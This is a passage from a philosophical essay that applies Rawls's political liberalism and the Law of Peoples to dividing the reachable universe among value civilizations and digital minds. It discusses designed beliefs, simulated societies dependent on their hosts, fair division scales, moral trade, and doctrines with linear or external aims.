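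It is hard to say how designing a belief differs from teaching it. Parents and schools pass on doctrines too, and Shulman and Bostrom observe that digital minds may have no natural default that a programmer could leave alone, so whoever builds one has to give it some preferences. Bostrom gives the example of parents who hope their child will take over the family farm and could legally inject a serum that guarantees it. They might refuse out of respect for the child's autonomy and still hope that the child chooses the farm. A digital mind that starts out with a doctrine but can examine and reject it is like a child raised on the farm, while one that can't reject the doctrine is like a child who had the injection.

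Outsiders could look for evidence of the difference. If a million designed minds have had liberty of conscience and access to every objection for a century, and none has given up the belief they were designed to hold, their design is probably sustaining it. This test would not be conclusive, since the makers could build in a few dissenters for show.

Rawls thought a society would need oppression to stay united around one doctrine, and rewriting the minds of dissenters would be a clear case of it. In *Digital Minds*, Mogensen, Saad and Butlin imagine captors who repeatedly alter a mind until it wants only to do what they want, and they think this could be a very serious wrong even if the mind suffered little. Making minds that never dissent is less clearly oppressive, because it does not override the convictions of an earlier self. A civilization of such minds might therefore stay united without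 any police. But its members would not be free people who happen to agree, and outsiders would have no reason to treat their unanimity as evidence that the doctrine is right.

None of this counts against the believers themselves, who did not choose their origin. If they have the two moral powers, they have the same claim to liberty as anyone else. But their makers may not use them to strengthen the doctrine's claim to more stars, and fixing its share before they are created prevents this.

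### Societies on someone else's hardware

A value civilization can live apart from others in a simulation, but the simulation has to run on a physical computer. Bostrom notes that whoever runs a simulation presumably has physical access to everything in it, although they may have reasons not to interfere. They could pause, copy or delete the society, or edit its members. Bostrom and Shulman point out that an attacker could replace a digital population and leave the hardware intact, which makes conquest more profitable than it is against humans, whose deaths destroy the economy the attacker wants.

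The inhabitants might not notice some kinds of interference. How much time they experience depends on how fast the computer runs. If the host slowed the computer to a thousandth of its speed, life inside would seem normal to anyone who could not see out. But while the inhabitants lived through one year, the expanding civilization would have a thousand years to settle nearby stars.

Such a society may have its own laws, language and religion, but it is not separate in the sense that matters for justice. Unlike Rawls's closed society, it depends on its host at every moment. If the host rations memory or limits the population, it coerces the inhabitants and, on the coercion account, must justify those rules to them. If the inhabitants supply research in return for electricity, the two societies are also trading. Even a host that never interferes influences the inhabitants, because they will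 avoid offending it if they know it can delete them.

To become separate, a simulated society would need its own hardware and power supply, and a way to defend them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) presents a case for giving digital people rights to hold property, make contracts and sue humans, but warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more power by legitimate means. A right to own the hardware it lives on would be a start towards separation and would protect the society from its host, but it would also give the society a base from which to expand.

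A cautious host might leave backups with several other civilizations, so that no single one could destroy the society. But each of them could then run its backup. If three did, there would be three populations with the same founders and memories, and they would have to settle whether they were entitled to one share or three.

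## Reasonableness between separate societies

A simulated society is safe only if its host keeps to fair terms even when the host could gain by breaking them. Rawls counts this willingness as part of being reasonable, but he is describing citizens who live under the same laws. The meaning of "reasonable" is less obvious for civilizations that rarely or never deal with each other.

Rawls defines reasonable people as those who are ready to offer and keep fair terms and who accept the burdens of judgment. Their readiness to keep fair terms distinguishes them from people who are merely rational. A trader who pays her debts only because a court would force her to is rational, since she pursues her own ends effectively, but not reasonable. Reasonable people need not be altruists, however, and they don't have to keep terms that everyone else is breaking.

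Accepting the burdens of judgment leads to toleration. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls holds that reasonable people think it unreasonable to use political power, "should they possess it", to repress reasonable doctrines that differ from their own.

### Keeping a division as a form of cooperation

Someone might argue that none of this applies after a separation:

1. To be reasonable is to deal fairly with others in cooperation.
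2. Separated civilizations do not cooperate.
3. So they are neither reasonable nor unreasonable towards each other.

The first step leaves out that Rawls defines reasonableness as a readiness. A shipwrecked trader can still be honest when there is nobody on the island to cheat. Likewise, the settled civilization could be ready to offer fair terms to neighbours it has never met, who would find this out if their ships arrived. The argument therefore shows at most that separated civilizations have few occasions to act on their reasonableness.

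The second step is doubtful too, because agreeing on a division and keeping to it looks like cooperation. *The Law of Peoples* contrasts cooperation with a slave economy, which runs on commands backed by force. A division that all parties accept, and that each respects because the others do, is clearly cooperation in this sense. Staying out of someone else's galaxy can be part of cooperation even though it involves no action. A fishing quota also consists mostly of not fishing, and it works only if many people who could catch more decide not to.

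Distance makes this kind of restraint more important. Suppose two civilizations are 1,000 light-years apart, and one of them seizes a star system on its own border that the agreement reserved for latecomers. The other sees this 1,000 years later, and if it sends a fleet at half the speed of light, the fleet takes another 2,000 years to arrive. The violator has used the system for 3,000 years before anyone can punish it, so the agreement depends much more on the parties' reasonableness than a contract between citizens does.

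The same delay makes it harder for each party to know whether the others are keeping the terms, and Rawls requires a party to keep them only if the others do. All the evidence is 1,000 years old. The parties might have to agree beforehand how long each will keep complying without new evidence.

The expansion of the universe will eventually carry some civilizations permanently out of each other's reach. They will then be unable to break their terms with each other. They will no longer cooperate in any useful sense, although each may still be the kind of civilization that would have kept the terms if it had been able to break them.

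### Toleration where no power is shared

Accepting the burdens of judgment seems to lose more of its purpose after a separation. Rawls holds that the citizens of a democracy exercise ultimate political power as a collective body. If Catholics used the state to suppress Buddhism, they would be using a power that belongs partly to Buddhists. Civilizations with separate governments share no political power, so the expanding civilization can base all its laws on its doctrine without taking anything that belongs to its neighbours.

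However, people can impose a doctrine on others with power that is entirely their own. If the crusading civilization builds a fleet and sends it to stamp out a religion elsewhere, its victims share no government with it that it could have misused, but they can still complain that it attacked them over a question on which honest people disagree. A crusading civilization that has no ships is already unreasonable if it would use them this way, since Rawls's phrase "should they possess it" covers power that a group does not yet have.

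Power also remains shared inside each civilization, so members of the hierarchical civilization who reject its doctrine can object to its laws just as they could in Rawls's closed society. Separation removes this objection only between civilizations, and only while they leave each other alone.

If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that people could go on disagreeing after correcting all their factual and conceptual errors, the crusading civilization might admit that its neighbours have reasoned as well as it has and still want their practice to end. That admission would not stop it. It would need to care about finding terms that its neighbours could also accept, so restraint between very advanced civilizations probably depends mostly on their readiness to keep fair terms.

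### Rawls's law for peoples

*The Law of Peoples* is Rawls's own attempt to extend reasonableness beyond a single society. He writes about *peoples* rather than states because he thinks of a people as having a moral character. On his account, a people offers other peoples fair terms and keeps to those terms even when it could gain by breaking them. A state, as he uses the word, may care mainly about power, and may seek to enlarge its empire or convert other societies to its religion.

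To find fair terms between peoples, Rawls uses the original position again. In the *second original position*, each party represents a liberal people, and no party knows the size of its people's territory or population, its relative strength, its natural resources or its level of economic development. The parties choose among interpretations of eight familiar principles:

1. Peoples are free and independent, and others must respect this.
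2. They keep their treaties.
3. They are equal, and are parties to the agreements that bind them.
4. They do not intervene in one another's affairs.
5. They may fight in self-defence but may not start wars for other reasons.
6. They honour human rights.
7. They observe limits on how they fight.
8. They assist peoples whose circumstances prevent them from having a just or decent government.

Rawls then asks whether some non-liberal societies could accept the same principles. He calls these societies *decent*, and describes decency as similar to reasonableness but weaker. A decent people has no aggressive aims. If it seeks more influence abroad, it does so in ways compatible with other societies' independence and religious liberty. At home, it secures basic human rights, including subsistence, personal property, freedom from slavery and some liberty of conscience, though not necessarily equal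 liberty. Its laws impose real moral duties, and its judges sincerely and not unreasonably believe that those laws serve a common good that takes everyone's fundamental interests into account. It also consults its members before making decisions.

Rawls's example is Kazanistan, an imaginary Muslim country. Its law does not separate religion from the state, and only Muslims may hold the highest political and judicial offices. People of other faiths can worship without fear and serve as senior officers in the army. Every person belongs to a group, and the government must consult each group through a body that includes some of that group's members. If a group objects to a policy, officials have to answer the objection on its merits, and the group may object again. Rawls imagines that such dissent has already led to important reforms in women's rights.

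Rawls thinks liberal peoples should tolerate Kazanistan, which means recognizing it as an equal member of the society of peoples and not just leaving it alone. He argues that contempt would cause resentment, and that a respected society is more likely to reform itself. He sees no inconsistency in treating peoples as equals even when their members are unequal within their own society. For instance, a government might consult the Catholic and Congregational churches on equal terms, though only the Catholic Church is hierarchical.

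*Outlaw states* refuse to comply with a reasonable law of peoples, and liberal and decent peoples do not tolerate them. Rawls also mentions *benevolent absolutisms*, which honour human rights but give their members no meaningful role in political decisions.

The hierarchical civilization isn't decent as it stands, because its excluded members have no say in the laws. Kazanistan, which it may otherwise resemble, gives its minorities a say. If the hierarchical civilization respects human rights, it is a benevolent absolutism, and it could become decent by setting up a genuine system of consultation, even if it never granted equality. The crusading civilization is an outlaw if it attacks, but it meets Rawls's condition on seeking influence if it only broadcasts arguments against the practice it hates. The expanding civilization might count as decent if it settles only galaxies that nobody else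 has a claim to, even though its desire for territory resembles that of the states Rawls distrusts.

No value civilization exactly fits Rawls's idea of a liberal people, because a value civilization is by definition organized around a comprehensive doctrine, and Rawls says that a liberal society, as such, has none. The settled civilization's members live as free equals, but if its constitution rests on their shared doctrine, it is closer to what Rawls calls a decent people, though an unusually egalitarian one.

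### Objections to tolerating decent peoples

Tan (2005), in *International Toleration*, argues that the analogy between tolerating doctrines at home and tolerating peoples abroad fails. A liberal state accepts citizens with nonliberal religions, but it doesn't let them replace its constitution with a nonliberal one. When a liberal people recognizes Kazanistan as an equal, it tolerates nonliberal politics as well as nonliberal beliefs, but Rawls's domestic theory supports tolerating only the beliefs. Tan (1998), in *Liberal toleration in Rawls's Law of Peoples*, had gone further and traced the fault to political liberalism's idea of toleration itself.

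Tan's other main complaint is that Rawls lets down dissenters. A woman in a decent society who objects to her subordinate position may have to do so through a male head of household or a religious leader, so the hierarchy she objects to controls how she can object. Tan wants liberal peoples to support dissenters in such a society and withhold full recognition from it. He separates judging a society from using force against it, and does not conclude that liberal peoples should invade.

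Tan also finds Rawls's procedure circular. Thomas Pogge had asked why the representatives of liberal peoples would settle for a short list of human rights when they could add free speech and democratic participation. Rawls answers that the representatives can't know that nonliberal societies are always proper targets for sanctions before they work out the law of peoples. But according to Tan, this gives them a reason to choose the shorter list only if they already want to tolerate such societies.

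*Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples* replies on Rawls's behalf that the representatives know their own peoples already guarantee liberal rights, so repeating these in an international charter would gain them nothing and would put more of their domestic affairs under outside control. This explains why a liberal people would not want the longer list for its own benefit. But the reply is less convincing given that Rawls says a liberal people tries to secure reasonable justice for all peoples. A people with that aim has some reason to care about the woman in the example, even though her rights would add nothing to its own.

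The paper also answers the charge that a society organized around one doctrine must be oppressive, as Rawls said of democracies. Many uses of state power restrict differences between people, and calling some of them oppressive requires a standard for how a state should use its power. If the standard is a list of liberal freedoms, every nonliberal society fails by definition, which assumes what the critics need to show. This seems right as a defence of Rawls's consistency, but it would not comfort the excluded members of the hierarchical civilization, who can object to their treatment without settling which theory of the state is correct.

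The paper bases its analogy with domestic toleration on an argument by Thomas Porter, who holds that the same principle underlies toleration within a society and between societies. Under this principle, liberals owe a justification to nonliberals who are willing, for the right reasons, to comply with liberal terms. A civilization that faithfully keeps to a division of resources would then be entitled to terms it could accept, even if its neighbours disliked how it lived. But the principle gives little guidance on what anyone owes to the members whom such a civilization excludes.

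Andrew Kuper, in *Rawlsian Global Justice* (2000), objects to making peoples the parties to an original position, and would have a single original position for all the world's individuals. Beitz (2000), in *Rawls's Law of peoples*, similarly says that Rawls differs from cosmopolitans mainly in tending to treat societies as moral agents with interests of their own. Rawls replies that a global original position would give everyone the rights of a citizen in a constitutional democracy, and so would assume from the start that only liberal societies are acceptable. Freeman (2006), in *The law of peoples, social cooperation, human rights, and distributive justice*, argues that Rawls's *difference principle*, which allows economic inequalities only if they most benefit the least advantaged, needs a legislature to apply it and a legal system to apply it to, and that no feasible world state could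 provide them.

Freeman's and Kuper's points are both even stronger between galaxies, but for different reasons. Rawls can start from existing peoples, with their histories and territories, whereas value civilizations do not exist until somebody divides the universe. Before then, there are only people with various convictions, many of them undecided, and it would be odd to let the future civilizations negotiate over who their members will be.

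The objection in Buchanan (2000), *Rawls's Law of Peoples*, applies only weakly to civilizations that don't trade and can barely communicate. Buchanan accepts that Rawls's principles seem plausible if they are only meant to govern relations between states. But he thinks the parties would choose quite different principles if they remembered that there is a global basic structure, and he calls Rawls's principles rules for "a vanished Westphalian world", a world of largely self-contained sovereign states. These civilizations would be more self-contained than European states ever were. The objection would still apply to any council or automated force that goes on administering the division, because it would be a shared institution with large effects on everyone.

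Rawls says that something like Kazanistan is the best we can realistically hope for. Tasioulas (2002), in *From Utopia to Kazanistan*, sees this as a counsel of despair that we need not accept. We would have less reason to accept it in a universe with plenty of room, because the parties could make a civilization's share conditional on letting dissenters leave with part of it.

### Representing value systems behind a veil

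Rawls never has to hide comprehensive doctrines from the parties in his second original position, because liberal peoples have none. Decent peoples do have them, but as *The Incoherence between Rawls's Theories of Justice* points out, his veil of ignorance lets the parties know whether they represent a liberal or a decent people. In a division of the universe, the sides differ most in their doctrines, and a party that knew its side's doctrine would argue for terms that favour that doctrine.

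We could therefore construct a new original position in which each party represents one doctrine and wants it to do as well as possible. The parties know general facts, including the amount of reachable resources and that some doctrines are satiable and others linear. They do not know which doctrine they represent, how many followers it has, how strong those followers are or how soon they could set out. They have to agree on a rule for dividing the resources and on rules for how the resulting civilizations will treat one another.

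The rules of conduct are the easier part, because nearly any doctrine does better if its followers are safe and others keep their agreements. The parties would probably adopt something like Rawls's principles on treaties and self-defence. A party might represent the crusading civilization, which would lose something under a ban on attacks, but it might equally represent the people the crusaders would attack.

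The division itself is much harder, because a given amount of resources is worth different things to different doctrines. Suppose there are 100 units of resources and two doctrines. One is satiable and wants 40 units, perhaps to keep those galaxies wild, and has no use for more. The other is linear. Suppose also that the parties want the worst-off doctrine to do as well as possible, as Rawls's parties do for the least advantaged citizens. They first need a scale to tell them which doctrine is worst off:

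| How the parties compare the doctrines | Units for the satiable doctrine | Units for the linear doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| By the units each receives | 50 | 50 |
| By how close each is to its maximum, counting all 100 units as the linear doctrine's maximum | 28.6 | 71.4 |
| The same, but counting a single unit as full success for the linear doctrine | 40 | 60 |

An equal division leaves the satiable doctrine with 10 units it can't use. On the second scale, both doctrines reach 71.4% of their maximum. On the third scale, the satiable doctrine is worse off until it has all it can use, and the linear doctrine gets the rest.

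Nothing in the linear doctrine favours the second scale over the third. If it receives *r* units, we can write its success as *cr*, where *c* is any positive number. Changing *c* from 1/100 to 1 doesn't affect how the doctrine ranks divisions, but it does affect how its success compares with the satiable doctrine's. Because a linear doctrine has no natural point of full success, the parties have to choose one, and that choice moves more than a tenth of the universe from one side to the other.

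The parties also would not know how cautious to be. Suppose they can take 50 units each for certain or hold a lottery in which each has some chance of getting everything. A society with a linear doctrine would prefer a 60% chance of all 100 units to a certain 50, because the expected amount is 60. A society with a satiable doctrine would take the certain 50, because that is all it wants and the lottery carries a 40% risk of getting nothing. Rawls's parties can be cautious because they are protecting liberties that every citizen needs, but a party that might represent either of these doctrines has no neutral attitude to risk.

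Rawls's argument against utilitarianism also fails here. He says that no people would accept hardships because another people benefits more. But a strictly utilitarian civilization would. If a neighbour could create twice as much happiness with the same galaxy, it would want the neighbour to have the galaxy. The parties can't rule out the principle of utility on Rawls's grounds when some of them may represent doctrines that require it.

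Resources are probably the best available scale, provided that the parties equalize what each side is entitled to and not what it ends up holding. Rawls does something similar among citizens, whom he expects to take responsibility for their ends. The satiable doctrine in the example would get 50 units and could trade away the 10 it can't use. It would then hold less than its neighbour without having been treated unfairly. This avoids comparing the two doctrines' success, though it doesn't entitle a linear doctrine to a larger share because of how much it could do with more.

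This leaves open which doctrines get a party. If the four test civilizations each have one, each is entitled to 25 units, but doctrines can gain by splitting just as civilizations can. If the expanding civilization's utilitarians divided into those who value pleasure and those who value satisfied desires, they would have two of the five parties and 40 units. Giving a party to every conceivable doctrine would be worse, since for each doctrine that values happiness there is another, possibly with no followers, that values misery just as much.

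Even if we required each doctrine to have actual followers, an original position made up of doctrines would leave most people without a representative. *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political* observes that few people have an all-embracing philosophy of life. Nor can we follow Rawls in admitting only societies that are already well-ordered, because if the parties represent only reasonable doctrines, we can't use the procedure to decide whether being reasonable should be a condition for getting a share. Someone has to defend that condition, or a less demanding one such as decency, on other grounds.

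The alternative is for the parties to represent persons who do not know which value system they hold. It then makes no difference how finely utilitarians divide their doctrine, and people without a settled philosophy count as much as anyone else. But the parties would also have to consider that they might represent an excluded member of the hierarchical civilization. They would be unlikely to agree to a division that left such people with no vote and no way to leave, so they would write some protection for individuals into the terms. If the parties represent value systems instead, the people excluded by the hierarchical civilization's doctrine have no representative, even though the doctrine itself does. Much of the dispute between Rawls and his critics therefore recurs as a choice about whom the parties should represent, which can't be settled from within the original position.

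## Doctrines whose aims cover the whole universe

Some parties to a division of the universe may have aims that they could not fulfil within any region of their own. An expanding civilization, for example, would like to use every star. A division can at least partly satisfy it, because each galaxy it receives brings it closer to its aim. A crusading civilization might need only one star for itself but want a certain practice to end everywhere else. It may gain little from a larger territory, because the practice can continue outside it.

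### How value grows with resources

Let *r* be the amount of resources devoted to a doctrine, and let *v*(*r*) be the most its followers could achieve with them by their own standard. Doctrines differ in the shape of this function:

| Doctrine | Example | What more resources add |
|---|---|---|
| Satiable | *v* = *r*/*a* up to *r* = *a*, then 1 | Nothing beyond *a* |
| Bounded | *v* = *r*/(*r* + *k*) | Less and less, as *v* approaches 1 without reaching it |
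| Unbounded, with diminishing returns | *v* = log₁₀(1 + *r*) | About the same for each tenfold increase |
| Linear | *v* = *cr* | The same for each unit |
| Superlinear | *v* = *r*² | More for each unit than for the one before |

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* calls a view bounded if no possible world could exceed some fixed amount of value. Whether a view is bounded doesn't show how easy it is to satisfy. The logarithmic doctrine in the table is unbounded, but if there are 10²² stars within reach, which is Forethought's figure, it scores 22 with all of them and 20 with only 1%, or about 91% of the achievable maximum. The bounded doctrine is linear in practice if *k* is a thousand times the number of reachable stars, since half the stars then give it 50.02% of the value that all of them would.

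Forethought thinks many doctrines that set an upper limit on value are nearly linear in practice. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, which may contain a vast number of alien civilizations, people from Earth can change the total only slightly, and a smooth curve is almost straight over a short distance. A truly linear doctrine is very hard to satisfy. The Milky Way is one of about 20 billion galaxies that people from Earth could affect, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

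A doctrine's followers may also need only one star to create most of the good they want, but still have reason to care about what happens around every other star because they want to prevent harm. Suppose their doctrine adds up goods and bads separately, with a limit on each, and one flourishing star system achieves more than half of all possible good. If the doctrine treats bads the same way, one miserable star system does more than half of all possible harm. A universe with one miserable system and 10²² flourishing ones would then achieve less than half of the maximum value.

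### What followers value and what they may claim

Followers of a linear doctrine would like to have resources without limit, but that does not determine how much they may claim from others. T. M. Scanlon illustrates this in *Preference and Urgency* (1975) with someone who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man cares more about the monument than about food, yet other people have a stronger reason to help him get enough to eat than to help with the monument.

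In *Social Unity and Primary Goods* (1982), Rawls compares a person who is content with milk, bread and beans with one who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. He denies that justice requires giving the second person more, because he holds citizens responsible for their ends. Ronald Dworkin's *What Is Equality?* (1981) describes Louis, who deliberately acquires expensive tastes in a society that guarantees everyone equal welfare. Louis would receive more resources, leaving less for everyone else. Dworkin thinks Louis may develop whatever tastes he likes, but must satisfy them from an equal share of resources.

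Robert Nozick's *utility monster*, by contrast, gains far more from any sacrifice than other people lose, so utilitarianism seems to require everyone else to give up everything for it. Shulman and Bostrom chose "super-beneficiary" as a politer term for such a being.

To compare the two cases, suppose there are 100 units of resources and two people. The first gets 1 unit of welfare from each unit of resources. The table shows how much the second would receive under three rules:

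| Second person | Equal welfare | Greatest total welfare | Equal resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive tastes (¼ unit of welfare per unit of resources) | 80 | 0 | 50 |
| Utility monster (4 units of welfare per unit of resources) | 20 | 100 | 50 |

Equal resources is the only rule under which nobody can change their share by becoming harder or easier to please. This matters a great deal to the settled civilization, whose wants are modest. A rule aimed at equal satisfaction would give it only one star for that reason, and a rule aimed at the greatest total satisfaction might leave it with none.

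G. A. Cohen objects in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (1989) that some people can't help having expensive tastes, and he would compensate them for their bad luck. A digital mind built to value endless expansion seems to qualify. Dworkin could reply that the mind doesn't regard its conviction as bad luck and wouldn't want to be rid of it. Compensation for a linear doctrine also has no natural stopping point, since after any transfer the next star is worth as much as the last. Cohen's argument might justify a somewhat larger share for such minds, but determining how much larger would require another principle.

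### Whether a linear doctrine can be reasonable

An expanding civilization that claims only its fair share looks reasonable, but its doctrine may give it no reason to stop at that share.

In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls includes classical utilitarianism, the best-known linear doctrine, in an example of an overlapping consensus. His utilitarian accepts the principles of justice as a satisfactory approximation to what the principle of utility would require, and perhaps the best workable one, because people know too little about how institutions work to apply that principle directly.

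Samuel Scheffler doubts this in *The Appeal of Political Liberalism* (1994). Much of Rawls's case for his principles is that people in the original position would choose them over the principle of utility. A utilitarian can't accept that reasoning, so she would be endorsing Rawls's principles without his reasons for them.

The approximation also gets much worse when the parties are dividing galaxies. Within one country, a utilitarian has good reason to doubt that she could increase total welfare by violating her fellow citizens' rights. If four civilizations each get a quarter of the universe, she can be fairly sure that the other three quarters will go to uses she considers almost worthless. Suppose her civilization could attack the others with a 50% chance of winning everything, in a war that would destroy a tenth of the resources. Attacking would raise its expected share from 25% of the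 universe's original resources to 45%. If she cares only about expected total welfare, she will favour the attack.

Rawls (1987), in *On the Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, objects that a modus vivendi depends on a lucky combination of circumstances. The utilitarian's reasons are moral, but her support depends on circumstances just as much. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, points out that if nobody can enforce a deal and breaking it would not damage anyone's reputation, most forms of consequentialism imply that a consequentialist should break it whenever that produces a better result. Civilizations a thousand light-years apart would often be in this position.

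A linear doctrine need not take this form. As Forethought notes, a view can assign a value to every outcome without always recommending the best one. Members of the expanding civilization could believe that twice as many happy minds are twice as good, but that they must not break treaties or seize other people's galaxies to create them. This civilization would be reasonable in Rawls's sense, while one that simply maximized would be reasonable only as long as it calculated that this would produce the most value. Neighbours might find it hard to tell the two apart, because a maximizer would have strong reason to pretend it accepted such limits.

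### Gains from moral trade

If the parties can trust each other, they can often improve on a fair division by exchanging parts of it. Ord calls a trade *moral trade* if differences in the parties' moral views make it possible. In his first example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares about animal suffering, and Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty. She agrees to give 1% of hers to the same cause if he stops eating meat. Both make a small sacrifice, and both think the world is better for it. *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc 2025) emphasizes that disagreement, which usually hinders cooperation, makes this deal worthwhile.

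Shulman and Bostrom's example involves much larger stakes. They compare three policies:

- (A) Humans get 100% of resources.
- (B) Super-beneficiaries get 100%.
- (C) Super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

For a total utilitarian, C is about 99.99% as good as B. Shulman and Bostrom think that C may also be at least 90% as good as A from an ordinary human perspective, since digital minds would make everyone so rich. The 90% estimate assumes that human values are very easy to satisfy. If they follow the bounded function *r*/(*r* + *k*), then *k* must be at most about a 90,000th of all resources.

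If the winner of a fight would take everything and the loser would get nothing of value, there is a wide range of odds at which both sides would prefer C to fighting. The utilitarians would prefer C unless their chance of winning was above 99.99%, and the humans would prefer it unless their own chance was above 90%.

However, C would score just as well if humans had been entitled to half of the universe, so the scores don't show that C is fair. Once vastly outnumbered, humans would also depend on the super-beneficiaries to keep the agreement. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to preserve the agreement.

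In stratified utopia, both sides gain because they value different regions. The ordinary side values all the nearby resources at 100 and all the distant ones at 1, and the unusual side does the reverse. If the disagreement point is an equal split of both regions, each side starts with a score of 50.5. The ordinary side then trades its half of the distant resources, which it values at 0.5, for the other half of the nearby resources, which it values at 50. The unusual side gains equally from this trade, so both scores rise to 100.

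The side with unusual values can favor the distant region without disliking nearby places. Bostrom and Shulman note that total views in population ethics give no weight to where goods are located. A total utilitarian would therefore value the distant region a hundred times as much as the nearby one if it contained a hundred times as many resources.

The outcome depends heavily on what would happen without a deal. If the ordinary side would otherwise control 99.5% of both regions, it starts with a score of about 100.5 and the unusual side with about 0.5. The ordinary side would no longer accept the full exchange, because its score would fall to 100. But it would gain from trading away up to half of all the distant resources for the last 0.5% of the nearby ones. The unusual side could end up with a score as high as 50.5, a hundred times what it started with, or gain almost nothing if the ordinary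 side bargained well. This supports Forethought's claim that a small minority could get much of what it wants through trade, but shows that trade doesn't guarantee it.

### Two linear doctrines that want the same matter

In the stratified utopia example, both sides' scores are linear in resources, so linearity by itself doesn't prevent trade. They gain from trade because they value nearby and distant resources at different rates. Suppose instead that two civilizations value every region at the same rate, but one wants to fill the universe with bliss and the other with wisdom. If the first gets a share *s* of the universe, it scores *s* and the other scores 1 − *s*, so whatever one gains from a transfer, the other loses.

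Both civilizations could still gain from what Forethought calls a hybrid good, such as a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. Suppose matter used this way produces a fraction *h*₁ of the bliss it could produce if devoted to bliss alone, and a fraction *h*₂ of the wisdom it could produce if devoted to wisdom alone. If *h*₁ + *h*₂ is greater than 1, both civilizations can do better than under any split. If both fractions are 70%, each civilization gets 70% of what it could have achieved with all the matter, compared with 50% under an equal split. If both are 30%, each does better by keeping its own half.

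Forethought doubts that people with linear doctrines will find many good hybrids. On any such view, the best use of matter is probably far better than almost all other uses, so changing it to serve a second aim would lose most of its value. People whose doctrines seem similar may even have less to trade than people whose doctrines are very different. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, while Claudia mostly cares about the environment. Annie and Bob would each probably gain more from a deal with Claudia than from a deal with each other.

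Linear parties also have less reason to avoid a fight. They value half of the universe for certain and a 50% chance of all of it equally, so only the losses from fighting favour a settlement. For parties with a superlinear doctrine, the gamble can be better. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines someone who thinks that a happy brain's value grows with the square of its size. If the universe contains an amount of matter *M*, half of it would produce a value of *M*²/4, while a 50% chance of all of it has an expected value of *M*²/2. Tomasik thinks that such agents are rare.

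Forethought gives two reasons why linear doctrines, which are now rare, may become more common. People might adopt them after reflecting with the help of superintelligent advisers, and wealth can shift people's spending towards their least satiable aims. To illustrate the second reason, suppose someone gets ln *c* units of satisfaction from spending *c* dollars on herself, and each dollar spent on a linear aim adds one millionth of a unit. She should spend her first million dollars on herself and everything beyond that on the linear aim. The linear aim would then get half of her money if she had two million dollars, and 99.9999% if she had a trillion.

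A person with linear aims may not be altruistic. She might want to own galaxies as collector's items or make as many blissful copies of herself as possible. Forethought estimates that billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. So great wealth has not yet made most of its owners very generous. Some of them may adopt linear aims that compete directly with those of altruists.

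The settled civilization's founders might trade away distant galaxies while they are too poor to imagine using them, and regret it when they are a billion times richer. But if everyone waits until they are that rich, more of them will want the same galaxies, and a deal will be harder to reach. This gives the parties another reason to bargain early but keep some galaxies in reserve.

### Aims about other people's territory

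None of this helps the crusading civilization much, because it cares about what its neighbours do. Dworkin distinguishes personal preferences, which concern one's own goods and opportunities, from *external preferences*, which concern other people's. In his example from *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), a community must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim prefer the pool because they admire athletes or consider theatre immoral. Dworkin argues that counting these preferences gives swimmers extra weight and makes theatregoers lose out because others disapprove of them.

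H. L. A. Hart replied in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979) that this isn't double counting, because each person's preference still counts only once. Hart seems right, but Dworkin's worry about the theatregoers doesn't depend on the charge of double counting. If a council dividing the universe counted the crusading civilization's wishes about its neighbours, the neighbours' freedom would depend on how many crusaders there were and how strongly they felt.

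A council that leaves out external preferences can still act to stop the torture of digital minds, but its reason must come from the victims' claims rather than the crusaders' distress. The worship of a rival god has no victims of this kind, unless the worshippers force someone to take part. Stopping torture and stopping rival worship are therefore morally different aims, even if the crusaders care about both equally.

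Amartya Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) proves that even a little individual liberty can conflict with what everyone prefers. His example is about who, if anyone, should read a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, but it works just as well with a ritual that the crusaders consider blasphemous. Suppose there are three options:

- *N*: nobody performs the ritual.
- *C*: only the crusaders perform it.
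- *O*: only their neighbours perform it.

The crusaders rank the options *N*, *C*, *O*, because they would rather go through the motions themselves than let their neighbours be corrupted. The neighbours most want to see the crusaders take part, so they rank them *C*, *O*, *N*. Sen's argument then goes as follows:

1. *N* and *C* differ only in what the crusaders do, so their preference should decide between them. *N* is better than *C*.
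2. *N* and *O* differ only in what the neighbours do, so *O* is better than *N*.
3. Everyone prefers *C* to *O*, so *C* is better than *O*.

These judgments form a circle, so whichever option the parties choose, another is better.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick answers that rights do not rank outcomes. Each side decides about its own conduct, and any collective choice has to respect those decisions. The neighbours perform the ritual and the crusaders don't, which is *O*. Separate territories with separate laws produce the same result. Both sides, however, would have preferred *C*. They could try to reach it through a contract in which the crusaders perform the ritual if the neighbours give it up. But Sen has pointed out that enforcing such a contract could be very intrusive, since someone would have to keep checking what people do in private.

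The critic's more serious objection is that some people's ideal worlds are intolerable to others. Suppose each of two civilizations scores 1 for every unit of resources used in its own way and −3 for every unit used in the other's way. If each gets one of two units and uses it, each scores −2. Both would score 0 if they left the resources unused, so dividing and using them makes both worse off. Both can benefit only if they change what they do inside their territories.

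In Ord's example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. The donations would roughly cancel out, so Rebecca and Christopher both give the money to Oxfam instead. Two civilizations that can't stand each other's utopias could likewise agree to leave some galaxies empty or fill them with something they both like.

Tomasik is more optimistic about a dispute very similar to the critic's. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if that eliminates most habitats. If each side has a 50% chance of winning complete control, and values winning at 100 and losing at 0, fighting is worth 50 to each. But the ecologists might care more about diversity and large animals than about the number of insects, and some might accept lifelike robots or simulations without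 the suffering. If the welfarists removed 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists cared about least, the result might be worth 60 to each side.

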